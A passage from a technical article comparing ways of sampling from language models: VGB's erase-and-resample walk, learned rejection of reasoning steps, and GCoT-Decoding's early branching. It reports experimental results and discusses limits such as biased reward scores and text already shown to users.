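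Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by about 80%. In the second test, however, the version with momentum was no closer to the target than token-by-token sampling.

Rohatgi and colleagues also built a task in which scores become informative late. The responses consist of short groups of bits, and the last bit of each group reveals whether an earlier choice was right. The scorer learned to use these last bits long before it learned to judge the choices themselves. At that stage, a sampler that can't go back has to guess, and it would guess ten groups correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB found correct responses in less time, even counting the steps it used for erasing.

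The gains were smaller when a half-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the target's distribution of test lengths better than token-by-token sampling. Its error was 70 against 92, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and the share of distinct tests. VGB also produced valid tests more often, but this advantage disappeared when the scorer was given only the model's internal state at the latest token instead of an average over the response.

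The last task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which the same model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The standard method forbids every token that contains an "e". One of its outputs includes the phrase "two hamburgars" because the sampler had committed to a word that needed an "e" and could only misspell it.

VGB needed no trained scorer here. The score was $\alpha^{n}$ for a prefix with no "e" and $n$ tokens left to generate, and zero once an "e" appeared. With this score, the chance of erasing is $\alpha/(\alpha+p)$, where $p$ is the base model's probability that the next token has no "e". For $\alpha=0.3$, the walk erases 25% of the time when $p$ is 0.9 and 86% of the time when $p$ is 0.05, so it tends to erase words it can't finish without an "e". Over a wide range of $\alpha$, GPT-4o-mini preferred VGB's sentences when judging coherence.

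### Redrawing only the current step

Much of VGB's computation comes from its ability to erase anything. Reconsidering only the newest piece takes less computation. CARDS does this with a reward model, and *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does it with the language model itself. The model writes a reasoning step of up to 2,048 tokens. A small trained add-on to the same model then accepts or rejects the step, and after a rejection the model draws a new step from the same prefix. The procedure allows eight attempts per step and twelve rejections per solution, and it never reopens an accepted step.

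To label steps for training, the researchers estimated how often the model could still reach the right answer from each prefix. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, this chance fell from 89% to 19%, yet no single step caused a statistically clear drop. The average loss was about 5 percentage points per step, and detecting a loss that small would take around 1,600 completions per prefix. When damage is this gradual, redrawing the latest step can't undo most of it.

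Some steps are clearly bad, however. Among 27 candidates for the same next step, the median chance of success was 94%, but two candidates had a chance of 50% or less. Rejection is useful for catching such steps. The researchers therefore labelled a step as bad only if it was the first to bring the chance of success clearly below a set fraction of its starting level. They left all later steps unlabelled because those may be harmless in themselves but follow an already damaged prefix.

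The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single attempt in brackets.

| Model | One attempt | Random rejection | Learned rejection | Majority vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% (1.14×) | 64.6% (1.21×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% (1.26×) | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
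| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% (1.14×) | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

Learned rejection nearly matched or slightly beat the accuracy of a vote among eight solutions, using about a sixth of the tokens. Three of the problem sets are small, so differences of a few points mean little, but accuracy rose for every model on every set. Random rejection did much worse, so the benefit came from choosing the right steps to redraw. The token counts leave out the computation the add-on uses to read each step and the many completions used to produce its training labels.

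Two changes to the training show what the add-on has to learn. When Xiong and colleagues labelled every step after the drop as bad, Qwen's accuracy fell to 57.1% and its token use rose to 1.62 times that of a single attempt. This is consistent with the procedure repeatedly redrawing steps when the real problem lay earlier. When they left out direct comparisons between steps drawn from the same prefix, accuracy fell to 58.5%. Without these comparisons, an add-on can do well in training by recognising hard problems, which doesn't help it choose among steps for the same problem.

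In the two-opening example, such a procedure would accept opening A and could then redraw only the ending, so it would never reach the response worth 10.

### Branching early

If openings are the main risk, a procedure can pursue several of them from the start instead of returning to them later. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model's own probabilities and no reward model. It ranks the possible first tokens, takes those in positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on (the Fibonacci sequence), and completes each one greedily. It skips some positions because the top few tokens often lead to the same mistake. When asked what three historical conflicts had in common, one model answered "diplomatic initiatives" or something close to it from its top three openings, and reached "historical wars" only from the eighth-ranked one.

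The method can then step back once in each response. It finds the first token whose probability drops below 0.2, goes back to the token before it, and tries two alternatives. Finally, it groups answers with similar meanings and returns the group with the highest total confidence.

On grade-school mathematics without example solutions in the prompt, GCoT-Decoding raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.9% with greedy decoding to 41.7%. A vote over ten random samples reached 28.5%. An earlier method that branches only at the first token, among the top-ranked candidates, reached 36.3% and did better than GCoT-Decoding on two other models. The earlier method's confidence measure requires a recognisable final answer, such as a number, but GCoT-Decoding does not.

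On a reading comprehension test with Gemma-7B, stepping back raised the share of responses containing the correct answer only slightly, from 52.7% to 54.6%. The method stepped back on 28% of the questions and corrected a wrong greedy answer in 36.5% of those cases. These corrections covered 10% of all questions, but the overall gain was only 1.9 percentage points, so the other openings had probably fixed most of these errors already. Stepping back at a random point, or late in the response, gave slightly worse results than not stepping back at all.

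Combining the answers mattered far more. When Luo and colleagues returned the single most confident response instead, the share fell to 41.9%, slightly below greedy decoding. So the extra openings helped on this test only because the method could pool their answers. Long essays and conversations may have no shared answer to pool.

### What erasing cannot repair

All of VGB's corrections rely on the score of the finished response. If that score is wrong, the walk converges to the wrong distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when final scores can be off by a factor of $\kappa$ in either direction, the probability of a response can be off by a factor of up to $\kappa^2$. At a temperature of 1, a reward error of one point either way can change the probability by a factor of up to 7.4, and running more steps does not reduce this error. In the main bracket test, the final score was itself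 a trained estimate. With the true reward, VGB could not have returned an incorrect string.

Like lookahead, better sampling can make a biased reward more harmful. If the response scored at 10 in the two-opening example should have scored 0, VGB would still produce it almost every time if run long enough, whereas ordinary sampling with the same prefix scores would usually miss it.

Erasing also works only on text that nobody has seen or acted on. Deleting tokens can't undo the harm once a user has read dangerous instructions or an agent has sent an email. VGB may return to the first token at any moment, so an interface that normally shows words as they are generated would have to hold back the entire response until the walk ends. It could release the text in blocks and forbid changes to released text, but each release would then be a commitment. Redrawing only the current step fits this setting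 better because the user waits for only one step at a time, although a bad step that gets through stays on the screen.

At that point, the model can still correct itself visibly in the text that follows. Reasoning models often do this, and recovery training teaches a model to do it after a harmful opening. In *The Value Axis* (2026), 1,584 of 4,550 attempts at competition problems contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", though the phrases alone do not show whether the model fixed anything. A visible correction also leaves the mistake in the prefix, where it continues to influence every later token.
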